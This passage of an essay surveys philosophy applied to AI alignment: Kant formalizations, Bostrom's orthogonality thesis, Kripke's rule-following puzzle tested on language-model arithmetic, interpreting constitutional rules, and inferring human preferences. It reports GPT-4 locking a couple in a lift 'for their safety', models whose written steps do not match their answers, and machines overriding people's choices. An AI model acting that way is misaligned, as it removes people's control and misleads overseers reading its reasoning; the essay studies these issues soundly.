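Singh's system passes all eight of her tests of faithfulness to Kant, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passes two. This isn't surprising, since she chose the tests and adjusted her version against them as she worked. More impressively, the formal work contributed something to philosophy. Kant's rule turned out to be inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so she had to exclude them. She reports that the philosophical literature doesn't discuss this restriction.

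Kant also stated the imperative as a rule that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) defines both notions with causal models of the kind Halpern uses. The means are the actions and consequences that together cause your goal. You treat someone as a means if the means affect her, and as an end if the goal affects her. Under the formalized rule, if you treat someone as a means, you must also treat her as an end.

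Jan gives up her money so that Karli can travel, and the goal does nothing for Jan, so Karli breaks the rule. But a customer who buys bread simply to eat it also seems to break the rule, because paying affects the baker, the rule counts good effects as well as bad ones, and the goal affects only the customer. Adding the baker's income to the customer's goals could fix the example, but most customers have no such goal. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the wrong of a false promise partly to the other person's lack of consent, which Lindner and Bentzen's rule doesn't mention. According to Singh, Lindner and Bentzen were only trying to show that ideas based on Kant's could be useful in machine ethics, not to interpret him correctly.

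### Can reason alone motivate?

Singh's program can prove that lying is prohibited, but the proof doesn't stop any machine from lying. She says a practical system would need another component to turn verdicts into instructions. Hume would have expected this, because he held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. He also held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Kant thought reason could move us by itself, and that the categorical imperative binds every rational being, whatever it wants.

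If Kant was right, we might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to behave and then behave that way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues against relying on this. His orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

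Hume's view supports the thesis by blocking the objection that great intelligence would bring certain moral beliefs, which would in turn bring good motives. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, and he gives three ways it could hold even if beliefs can motivate by themselves. The machine might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the moral beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

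A Kantian can reply that full rationality limits which ends an agent may have, so a perfect reasoner would give up some of its goals. Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning.

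The reply is convincing as far as safety is concerned, because a machine that Kantians consider irrational could still plan well enough to do enormous damage. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. This follows only if very intelligent machines must also come to know those truths, and the second of Bostrom's three possibilities is that they need not. It's unclear whether a machine could become superb at predicting people while missing something that every rational being is supposed to be able to see. The orthogonality thesis is also only about which combinations are possible, not which goals training is likely to produce.

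The formal results on reward hacking and quantilizers don't depend on whether rationality constrains an agent's goals, because they take the goal as given. It is a standard theorem of reinforcement learning that every reward function in a finite environment has an optimal policy when later rewards count for less. A Kantian can accept this theorem and still deny that maximizing an arbitrary reward is all there is to rationality, so the theorem doesn't prove orthogonality.

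The Kantian logics don't settle the dispute either. Olson's includes rules about willing, such as that an agent who wills something doesn't also will its opposite. A machine whose only goal is to count sand can obey that rule. The universal law test excludes some maxims, but Olson and Singh both assume it as an axiom. A formal result in Kant's favour would have to derive a limit on a machine's goals from its ability to predict and plan, without assuming that test.

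## Does Wittgenstein's rule-following problem tell engineers anything new?

To apply Kant's universal law test, we imagine what would happen if everyone acted on a rule, which assumes we already know what acting on it would involve. Wittgenstein questioned that assumption in sections 185 to 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which begin with a pupil who learns to add two but goes astray after 1000. When his teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. She can show him her examples again, but they fit his continuation too. If she explains the rule in other words, he may apply the explanation just as strangely.

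Wittgenstein says in section 198 that interpretations don't determine meaning by themselves. In section 201 he draws a paradox from this. If we can interpret a rule to agree with any action, we can also interpret it to conflict with any action, so nobody could follow or break it. He replies that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and they show this in what they do. Following a rule is a practice that people learn through training and correction, and a teacher who has run out of reasons can only say that this is simply what she does. In section 242 he adds that people have to agree in their judgments as well as their definitions. If people with identical rulers kept getting different lengths for the same table, we would have no practice of measuring.

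These remarks relate to Wittgenstein's claim earlier in the book that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language, an idea known as "meaning as use". By "use" he meant what people do with the word, including teaching it and correcting each other, as well as which words they put next to it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sharper argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

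*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus in the past, then to be faithful to that meaning you should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. You might say that you learned a method: count out two heaps, then count them together. He will reply that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items.

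Hume's problem is different from Kripke's, although grue and quus look alike. Someone who could see the future would know what colour the next emerald will be, so Hume's doubt wouldn't trouble her. Kripke's sceptic claims that even someone who knew everything about you, including every thought you have ever had, would find nothing that made you mean plus by "plus". Solomonoff's method might well favour plus, because its program is shorter, but that wouldn't answer the sceptic. A prior ranks hypotheses about what the facts are, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function you meant. In the coin game, nobody doubted that the coin was the goal, so the agent's failure was an example of Hume's problem. Kripke's problem would arise if nobody's intentions had settled what the goal was.

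The most natural reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer with the sum, even for questions nobody had asked. Kripke raised three objections. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Many people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and on this account those mistakes would be correct answers for some other function they meant. And meaning plus makes the sum the answer you ought to give, which a mere disposition to give it does not.

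Kripke used the same objections against the suggestion that a machine could embody the rule. A real calculator runs out of digits and eventually breaks. Its wiring determines what it displays, but which displays count as malfunctions depends on what its designer intended. This is probably the part of his book closest to an engineer's work, though engineers already knew that a program can't serve as its own specification.

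Kripke, in an answer he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what that person means. On this view, we are entitled to say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her or stop trusting her sums if they don't. Critics object that the community's record is finite too, so the sceptic can ask what makes it true that *we* mean plus.

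Other philosophers think Kripke got Wittgenstein wrong. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and separately John McDowell, pointed out in 1984 that Kripke builds his case on the first paragraph of section 201, although Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding in the next. On their reading, Wittgenstein was attacking the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and he did not need a community to replace a missing fact. Kripke himself said he was presenting the argument as it had struck him. The difference matters a little for engineering, because a designer can do nothing about Kripke's puzzle but can learn from the other reading that adding more written explanation to a rule will never fully settle how to apply it.

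### Ten models and a school rule

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. They treat such a model as a working version of meaning as use, since it learns what a word contributes from the contexts where it occurs. (This is much narrower than what Wittgenstein meant by use.) The training data play the role of your past sums. If a finite record never determines a rule, a high score on held-back examples doesn't show that the model has acquired one, and a test on unfamiliar inputs only makes the record longer. The paper proposes testing abstraction and recursion separately. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables to form a general function, and recursion repeatedly applies a procedure to its own output.

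They first trained six fairly small models on addition and then gave them longer numbers to add. These are some of the results for completely correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
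| Qwen3-0.6B with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Marking the columns shows the model which digits line up, but not how to carry. Another method trained Llama-3.2-1B to represent numbers better. Afterwards, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations) recovered the last digit of the sum 84.8 per cent of the time, up from 12.7 per cent. The model still got almost no sums right at three or four extra digits.

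The abstraction test used 214 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to write the first problem as a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then apply its own formula to the second to get $3,485. Ten models were tested, all open and with at most about 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use the formula.

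The experimenters then used bigger numbers, the largest in each problem running to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score through the formula fell to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got nothing right, although it still wrote the correct formula about 78 per cent of the time. A simpler test on 190 addition and subtraction problems compared numerical answers with formulas. Qwen3-8B got 90.0 per cent of the numbers and 64.7 per cent of the formulas right, but the scoring rejected equivalent formulas that were written differently from the expected one. With five worked examples in the prompt, some of the smallest models did better on the formulas than on the numbers.

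In a further test, the ten models received 500 yes-or-no geometry questions and the rule for answering them. The OLMo model answered 57.4 per cent correctly, but only 17.6 per cent of its responses had both the right answer and sound reasoning.

The recursion test spelled out a procedure for column addition and required every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on five-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct set of steps. When asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero for the new digit at every step, which would have produced 100000, but then gave the right answer, 96460.

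### Do these experiments test Kripke's claim?

The addition experiments mostly test length generalization, which is whether a system that handles short inputs also handles long ones. Every score compares the model's answer with the true sum. This is a sensible way to grade arithmetic, but it assumes that "+" means plus, which is what the sceptic questions. The models also weren't following anything like quus. A quus-follower would reliably answer 5 for large enough numbers, but these models made many kinds of errors, as a person would when adding 35-digit numbers in her head.

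One of the paper's controls supports this interpretation. With the 13-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B scored 43.5 per cent when it used its own formula and 45.3 per cent when it received the same labelled quantities and answered directly. Writing a formula therefore made little difference, and the trouble was probably the arithmetic. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent a long numeral and whether it can apply the procedure to one. They had switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and the models had no calculator, so we can't infer from the scores what stronger systems can do.

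No score could have counted against Kripke's claim, because even a model that added million-digit numbers perfectly would have a finite record. When marking the columns did help, Barman and colleagues took this as support for their diagnosis, because the examples alone didn't supply that structure. The empirical claim that these models don't reliably extend addition passes the risk test because it could have turned out false, but the philosophical claim doesn't pass in this setting.

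Kripke's question does make a difference in Barman and colleagues' appendix on "learning in the limit". Suppose a learner has to decide whether every number in an endless sequence is positive. It can answer yes until it meets a negative number and then switch permanently to no, so it changes its answer at most once and ends up right. This is a modest answer to Hume, but Barman and colleagues point out that it doesn't answer Kripke, because it assumes that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows. They also restate a 2023 theorem, which Asher co-authored, that a learner can't succeed in this way if it treats all continuations outside its training data as about equally likely. The theorem depends mainly on that assumption, much as the no-free-lunch theorems do.

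The most useful result for safety is the gap between correct sums and correct steps, because a developer who reads a model's working might trust the model for the wrong reason. But other researchers had reached similar conclusions without drawing on Kripke. Barman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others, who looked inside language models and found that they did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one general algorithm.

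### When one example is enough

A few short examples determine all the other outputs of a filter-equivariant function, a type of function on lists. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, start from quus and ask a similar question about reversing a list. If reverse [2, 3] = [3, 2], why should reverse [2, 4, 3] be [3, 4, 2] and not, say, [2, 4, 3]?

To filter a list is to keep only the items that pass some test, such as being even. A function *f* is filter-equivariant if, for every such test, filtering before or after applying *f* gives the same result:

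*f*(filter(list)) = filter(*f*(list)).

Reversing a list has this property, and so does sorting it. For example, you get [4, 2] whether you remove the odd numbers from [1, 2, 3, 4] before or after reversing it. A function that repeats the first item once, the second twice and the third three times doesn't have the property, because removing an item changes the positions of the ones after it.

The argument about reverse needs another symmetry, called map-equivariance. It requires that replacing the items, for instance by adding one to each, gives the same result whether we do it before or after applying *f*. So *f* can't depend on what the items are. If *f* turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must swap every pair, because we can replace 2 and 3 with any other two items.

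Now take [2, 4, 3]. Removing one item at a time leaves three pairs, and we know what *f* does to each of them:

*f*[2, 4] = [4, 2], *f*[2, 3] = [3, 2], *f*[4, 3] = [3, 4].

By filter-equivariance, removing one item from *f*[2, 4, 3] must leave [4, 2], [3, 2] or [3, 4]. So 4 comes before 2, 3 comes before 2, and 3 comes before 4. The only possible answer is [3, 4, 2]. The quus-like answer [2, 4, 3] fails because removing the 4 leaves [2, 3], but *f*[2, 3] is [3, 2]. If a list contains the same item twice, we can label the copies, apply *f* and then remove the labels.

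The amalgamation algorithm does this for lists of any length. It applies *f* to every sublist that contains exactly two different values. The item that most often comes first in the outputs must be first in the full answer. The algorithm writes that item down, deletes it from the front of every output that starts with it, and repeats. For our list, the first items are 4, 3 and 3, so it writes 3. The outputs are now [4, 2], [2] and [4], so it writes 4, and then 2.

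Functions that are only filter-equivariant need more examples. To find *f*[3, 2, 1, 2] for a function like sorting, we need its results on [2, 1, 2], [3, 2, 2] and [3, 1]. With both symmetries, one example is enough. Lewis and colleagues prove that only two such functions return each item exactly once. One leaves every list as it is and the other reverses it, so we can tell which we have from a single pair.

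Lewis and colleagues describe their contribution as "mathematical, rather than philosophical", and this is right. A sceptic can ask how we know that "filter" doesn't mean "quilter", and they say their symmetries could be open to such a regress. The theorem replaces the question of how to continue a function with the question of which symmetries to require, and someone still has to answer that. It also doesn't cover Kripke's own example, addition, because neighbouring digits in column addition affect each other through carrying, although Lewis and colleagues hope that an extended version might.

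The paper suggests that building such symmetries into neural networks could improve length generalization, but leaves this for future work. If it succeeds, developers could test a network on short inputs and get a guarantee about long ones. The proofs use functional programming and category theory, where map-equivariance was already a standard notion. Kripke supplied the paper's opening example and perhaps its way of asking the question, but the practical problem of length generalization would have been reason enough to do the work without him.

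### Rules written in English

Rules for list functions are exact, but developers also train models on principles written in ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes its own answer against a written principle picked at random from a list, then rewrites the answer. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use these judgments as the training signal. A person or a model therefore has to decide what the principle requires in each case.

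*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers said that some time had passed, GPT-4 applied the same law but let the couple out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

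In 2024 some philosophers built a framework for such cases directly on Wittgenstein's work. They argue that people follow rules in similar ways because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture, while a machine has only the symbols. Suppose we tell a machine to pack as many oranges as possible into a crate and it squashes them. We can add an exception for squashing, but we will never finish listing exceptions, and people from different backgrounds will interpret the list differently. More precise programming helps only up to a point, because programmers also learned their formal languages through training in a group.

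Under the framework, machines would learn from practice. A machine could watch people give and carry out commands in many settings, or it could act and be told only whether the result was satisfactory. The trainer shouldn't explain why, because the machine would have to interpret the explanation. The machine would also record the trainer's background, and developers might build different systems for different groups.

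Wittgenstein clearly influenced this work, but it contains no formal definition, algorithm or experiment. Training from human judgments of better and worse outputs was also several years old by then. The framework's contrast between people and machines seems too sharp for modern networks, which learn from enormous numbers of examples of human writing. The work also acknowledges that nothing in the framework settles a completely new case. For example, if a chess player knocks over some pieces and has to put them back, the rules may not cover whether the time counts against her, and no earlier practice does either.

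Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches much the same diagnosis without citing Wittgenstein. His philosophical source is Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we come to understand a text partly by applying it to our own situation. Razeghi infers that some of a model's values will show only in what it does, such as whether it asks a question, refuses or gives a cautious answer. An audit that scores a fixed set of responses may miss this. If the penalty for a bad response is at most *L*, he shows that

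|risk in use − risk in the audit| ≤ 2 × *L* × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the model's own responses differ in probability from the fixed ones. For example, suppose every response in the audit is a safe refusal, but the model itself complies with a dangerous request 10 per cent of the time. If compliance has a penalty of 1, the audit reports a risk of 0 and the real risk is 0.1. TV is also 0.1, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.2. The bound is a standard fact about probability (for penalties that are never negative it holds even without the 2), and Razeghi says it isn't meant to model interpretation. It would hold just as well if Gadamer had never written anything.

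### Measuring disagreement

Razeghi takes his evidence from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, in which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how much freedom the judges of a model's answers have. If someone complains of tiredness and poor concentration, the model could list possible illnesses, send them to a doctor or calm them down. Accuracy, deference to experts and reducing anxiety are all reasonable principles, but they favour different answers. Buyl and colleagues separate cases where the principles agree, cases where they conflict, and cases where none favours either answer. In the last two kinds of case, the principles alone can't determine the verdict. Buyl and colleagues report that human judges often go against the principles even when all of them agree.

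He and colleagues measured disagreement about individual rules. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and asked five models whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85 per cent.

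These figures probably overstate how often people would find the rules hard to apply to a difficult case. The conversations were a random sample of ordinary use, so many presumably had nothing to do with the rule. Judges could disagree about whether a model that corrects someone's spelling has indicated a desire solely for humanity's benefit, while agreeing about every case the rule's writers cared about.

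He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to tell the judges how to read the rule, using 12 strategies based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading a text narrowly or broadly. They tested this on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Judges who received no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. The paper also argues that allowing fewer strategies can never increase disagreement, which isn't true in general. If ten of the 12 strategies say that a response complies and two say that it doesn't, keeping only one of each produces an even split.

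The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the 12 strategies. The score was entropy, which here is 0 if all the verdicts agree and 1 if they split evenly. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, while "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" scored 0.033. A rule about respecting everyone's privacy, property and other rights dropped from 0.345 to 0.096 when it was reworded as a rule against infringing them. Seven people compared the wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the paper recommends.

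Agreement is easy to get if the rule's meaning is allowed to change. A rule that every response satisfies would produce complete agreement and score 0. Checks by human readers help prevent this, as does the penalty for large edits in one version of the method. But even the recommended wordings change the meaning somewhat. For example, a response about spelling doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, but it is harder to say that the response respects anyone's privacy. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may still not match what the rule's writer intended.

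### Who needed Wittgenstein?

He and colleagues' measurements would almost certainly exist without Wittgenstein, because they come from American law, where judges have argued for centuries about how to read statutes. Barman and colleagues needed Kripke for their argument, but similar tests of arithmetic already existed. The 2024 framework couldn't exist without Wittgenstein, but it has the least formal content of any of this work. These cases give little support to the claim that Wittgenstein's remarks supply definitions for formal research. The claim that his remarks reveal limits is stronger, though others reached the same conclusion from Gadamer and from the law.

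The legal route isn't completely independent of Wittgenstein, who influenced it indirectly. Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules always leave some cases open. Hart took the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, and cited Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules in his notes.

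Hart also said that principles of interpretation can reduce uncertainty about a rule but can't remove it, because they are general rules too and need interpreting themselves. This applies directly to He and colleagues' first remedy. Wittgenstein's teacher discovers much the same thing when she tries to explain "add two". The results also fit Hart's point, since only a few of the 12 strategies reduced disagreement about "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

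## Can a person's values be read off their behaviour?

If written rules always need interpreting, a machine might do better to watch people and work out what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a poker hand to show why this is difficult. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the other tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and believe, going by the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he does have them. She wants to win in the first case and lose in the second, but she makes the same move in both because her beliefs about the cards also differ.

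### Radical interpretation

Radical interpretation means working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings from its behaviour and circumstances alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the name in a 1973 article, building on Quine's work on translation. If a speaker of an unknown language utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, she may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. We can't work out what she means without assuming something about what she believes, or work out what she believes without assuming something about what she means. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out both at once, and compared this to decision theory, where a choice depends on beliefs and desires together.

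Davidson relied on the principle of charity to choose between the possible readings. The interpreter looks for a reading that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. This rules out the reading on which the speaker is always wrong about the rain.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis posed a larger version of the problem by asking how far the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer, but he wasn't offering a practical method for finding it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's can use every physical fact about Karl, including what happens inside his brain.

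1. (Charity) Karl believes and desires what he ought to, which in practice means roughly what we would believe and desire in his place.
2. (Rationalization) His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
3. (Truthfulness) He tries to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
4. (Generativity) A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
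5. (Manifestation) Unless he has some reason to deceive people, what he is disposed to say shows what he believes.
6. (Triangle) His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity leaves room for mistakes. If Karl's evidence would have misled us too, we should assume it misled him. Lewis accepted that when no reading fits all the constraints, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two quite different readings could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

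Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that an agent's choices leave her beliefs and desires radically underdetermined, as Lewis had thought. Philosophers often take theorems in decision theory, proved by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, to show that choices determine both if they are orderly enough. Elliott argues that this is a mistake.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

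Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from a policy, usually a person's, and looking for the reward behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward that would make them do a task well. They expected the reward to be a much shorter description of behaviour than the policy. For instance, a driver's reward might depend only on arriving, comfort and collisions, and it would still apply on roads she had never seen.

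Many rewards fit any given policy. A reward of zero for everything fits all of them, since every policy is then as good as any other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work assumes instead that people are "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

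exp(β × value of the option),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If tea is worth 1 more to someone than coffee, she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could recover from unlimited data if its assumption about how people choose were exactly right. A perfect chooser's behaviour reveals only which actions are best in each situation. A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so their mistakes also show how much better one option is than another. If such a person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and tea over water 95 per cent of the time, the gap in value between tea and water is about three times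 the gap between tea and coffee. Comparisons by someone who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than those by someone who never does. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this depends heavily on the mistakes following the exponential formula.

Even if a person's choices are Boltzmann-rational, they leave the reward ambiguous in two ways. The first is harmless. For example, if we ignore discounting, a bonus for entering the kitchen that is taken back on leaving never changes which plan is best. The second can do damage when the learner uses the reward somewhere new. Suppose taxis get Alice to work on time half the time, and being on time is worth 2 to her and being late is worth 0. A reward of 0 for being on time and 2 for being late has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If Alice moves to a city where taxis are always late, a machine with the wrong reward will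 keep ordering them for her. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of different outcomes have changed, the learned reward can favour anything.

The result holds only if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports a 2022 proof that learners can avoid the problem by observing behaviour in several environments that differ in the right way.

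### Tom and the cake

People also repeat the same mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked what a learner could infer without knowing how the person goes wrong. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. They assume that the learner already knows this policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

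For example, Tom orders fruit when he chooses lunch in advance but eats cake if it is within reach. At least four pairs fit this behaviour.

| Reading | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Chooses the higher reward, but gives in to cake within reach |
| Rational | 1 for fruit in advance and for cake within reach, otherwise 0 | Chooses the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for fruit in advance and for cake within reach, otherwise 0 | Chooses the lower reward |
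| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Does what Tom does, whatever the reward |

Under the reasonable reading of Tom's behaviour, a machine designed to help him would hide the cake, and under the rational reading it would leave the cake out. Under the anti-rational reading, it would bring him cake when he ordered fruit and take the cake away when he reached for it. Under the indifferent reading, it would have no reason to do anything.

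We might hope the most reasonable reading of a person's behaviour is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward.

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into Tom's policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
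2. Given the policy, a few lines of code produce each of the other three readings. For the rational one, the reward is 1 if the policy would choose this action and 0 if not, and the planner picks the highest reward. The anti-rational one adds two minus signs. For the indifferent one, the planner follows the policy and the reward is 0.
3. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible pair, however complicated Tom is.

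We can also apply the minus signs to the reasonable reading. Tom then dislikes fruit and seeks out what he dislikes, except when cake is within reach. This pair is almost exactly as simple as the original.

So the reasonable reading can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complicated. A reasonable reading has to specify which of Tom's choices are mistakes and how serious they are, and the policy doesn't contain that information. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of each effect. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that such judgments depend on more than the behaviour.

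The proof doesn't quite show that simplicity is useless, because it counts two pairs as about equally simple if their lengths differ by a small constant. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, every extra bit halves the probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the reasonable reading starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. If the conjecture is true, though, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong readings, and no observation of Tom could correct it. As with "grue", the lengths also depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol.

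### The kitchen knife

When Armstrong posted a version of the argument on LessWrong, one commenter replied that ordinary assumptions about people rule out the silly interpretations. That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. The anti-rational interpretations imply that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent one implies that they didn't care.

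Armstrong agreed that any particular interpretation is easy to reject in this way, but said that there are a great many more, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would in effect mean writing the right reward by hand. The reader thought that a few sensible constraints would remove most of the dangerous interpretations. The reader also thought Armstrong had shown only that simplicity alone was not a sufficient constraint, which is a fair description of the theorem.

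The knife doesn't help rule out the rational reading, because the reader wanted a sandwich and made one. This reading is probably the most worrying in practice. If a company shows someone a manipulative advert and she buys the product, its software may infer that she really likes the product. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that machine learning systems may already be making this mistake.

The reader also sketched a method that would score each pair on how well it predicts a person's choices, give some credit if the reward alone predicts them, and penalize complexity. This might well work for occasional slips. If Tom ate cake once in a hundred lunches, adding an exception to his reward wouldn't be worth the extra complexity. But if he eats cake whenever it is within reach, a reward with that exception fits better and is only slightly more complicated. The method would then treat his weakness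 as something he wants, even though regular weaknesses are where he most needs help.

We could also compare Tom with other people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, said that he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl isn't a unique being. If most people say they regret eating cake on impulse, that seems good evidence about Tom. But saying so is behaviour too, and everyone's behaviour taken together also has rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings. To use this evidence, we have to assume that people who express regret usually mean it.

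Finding the right reward would not be enough to make a machine safe. Armstrong and Mindermann define "overriding" a person's reward as putting them in a situation where their behaviour scores poorly on that reward. There is no natural default situation to compare against, so a machine also overrides a person's reward if it merely fails to make them perfectly rational. A machine that only maximized a person's reward would therefore have a reason to take their decisions away from them.

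### Has charity improved the inference?

Two of Lewis's constraints handle Tom's case fairly well. Rationalization excludes the anti-rational and indifferent readings, because neither gives Tom a good reason for what he does. Charity counts against the rational reading, since most of us don't think cake becomes more worth eating when it is nearer. But to program Charity, someone would have to write down what we would want in another person's place, which is much of what inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to learn.

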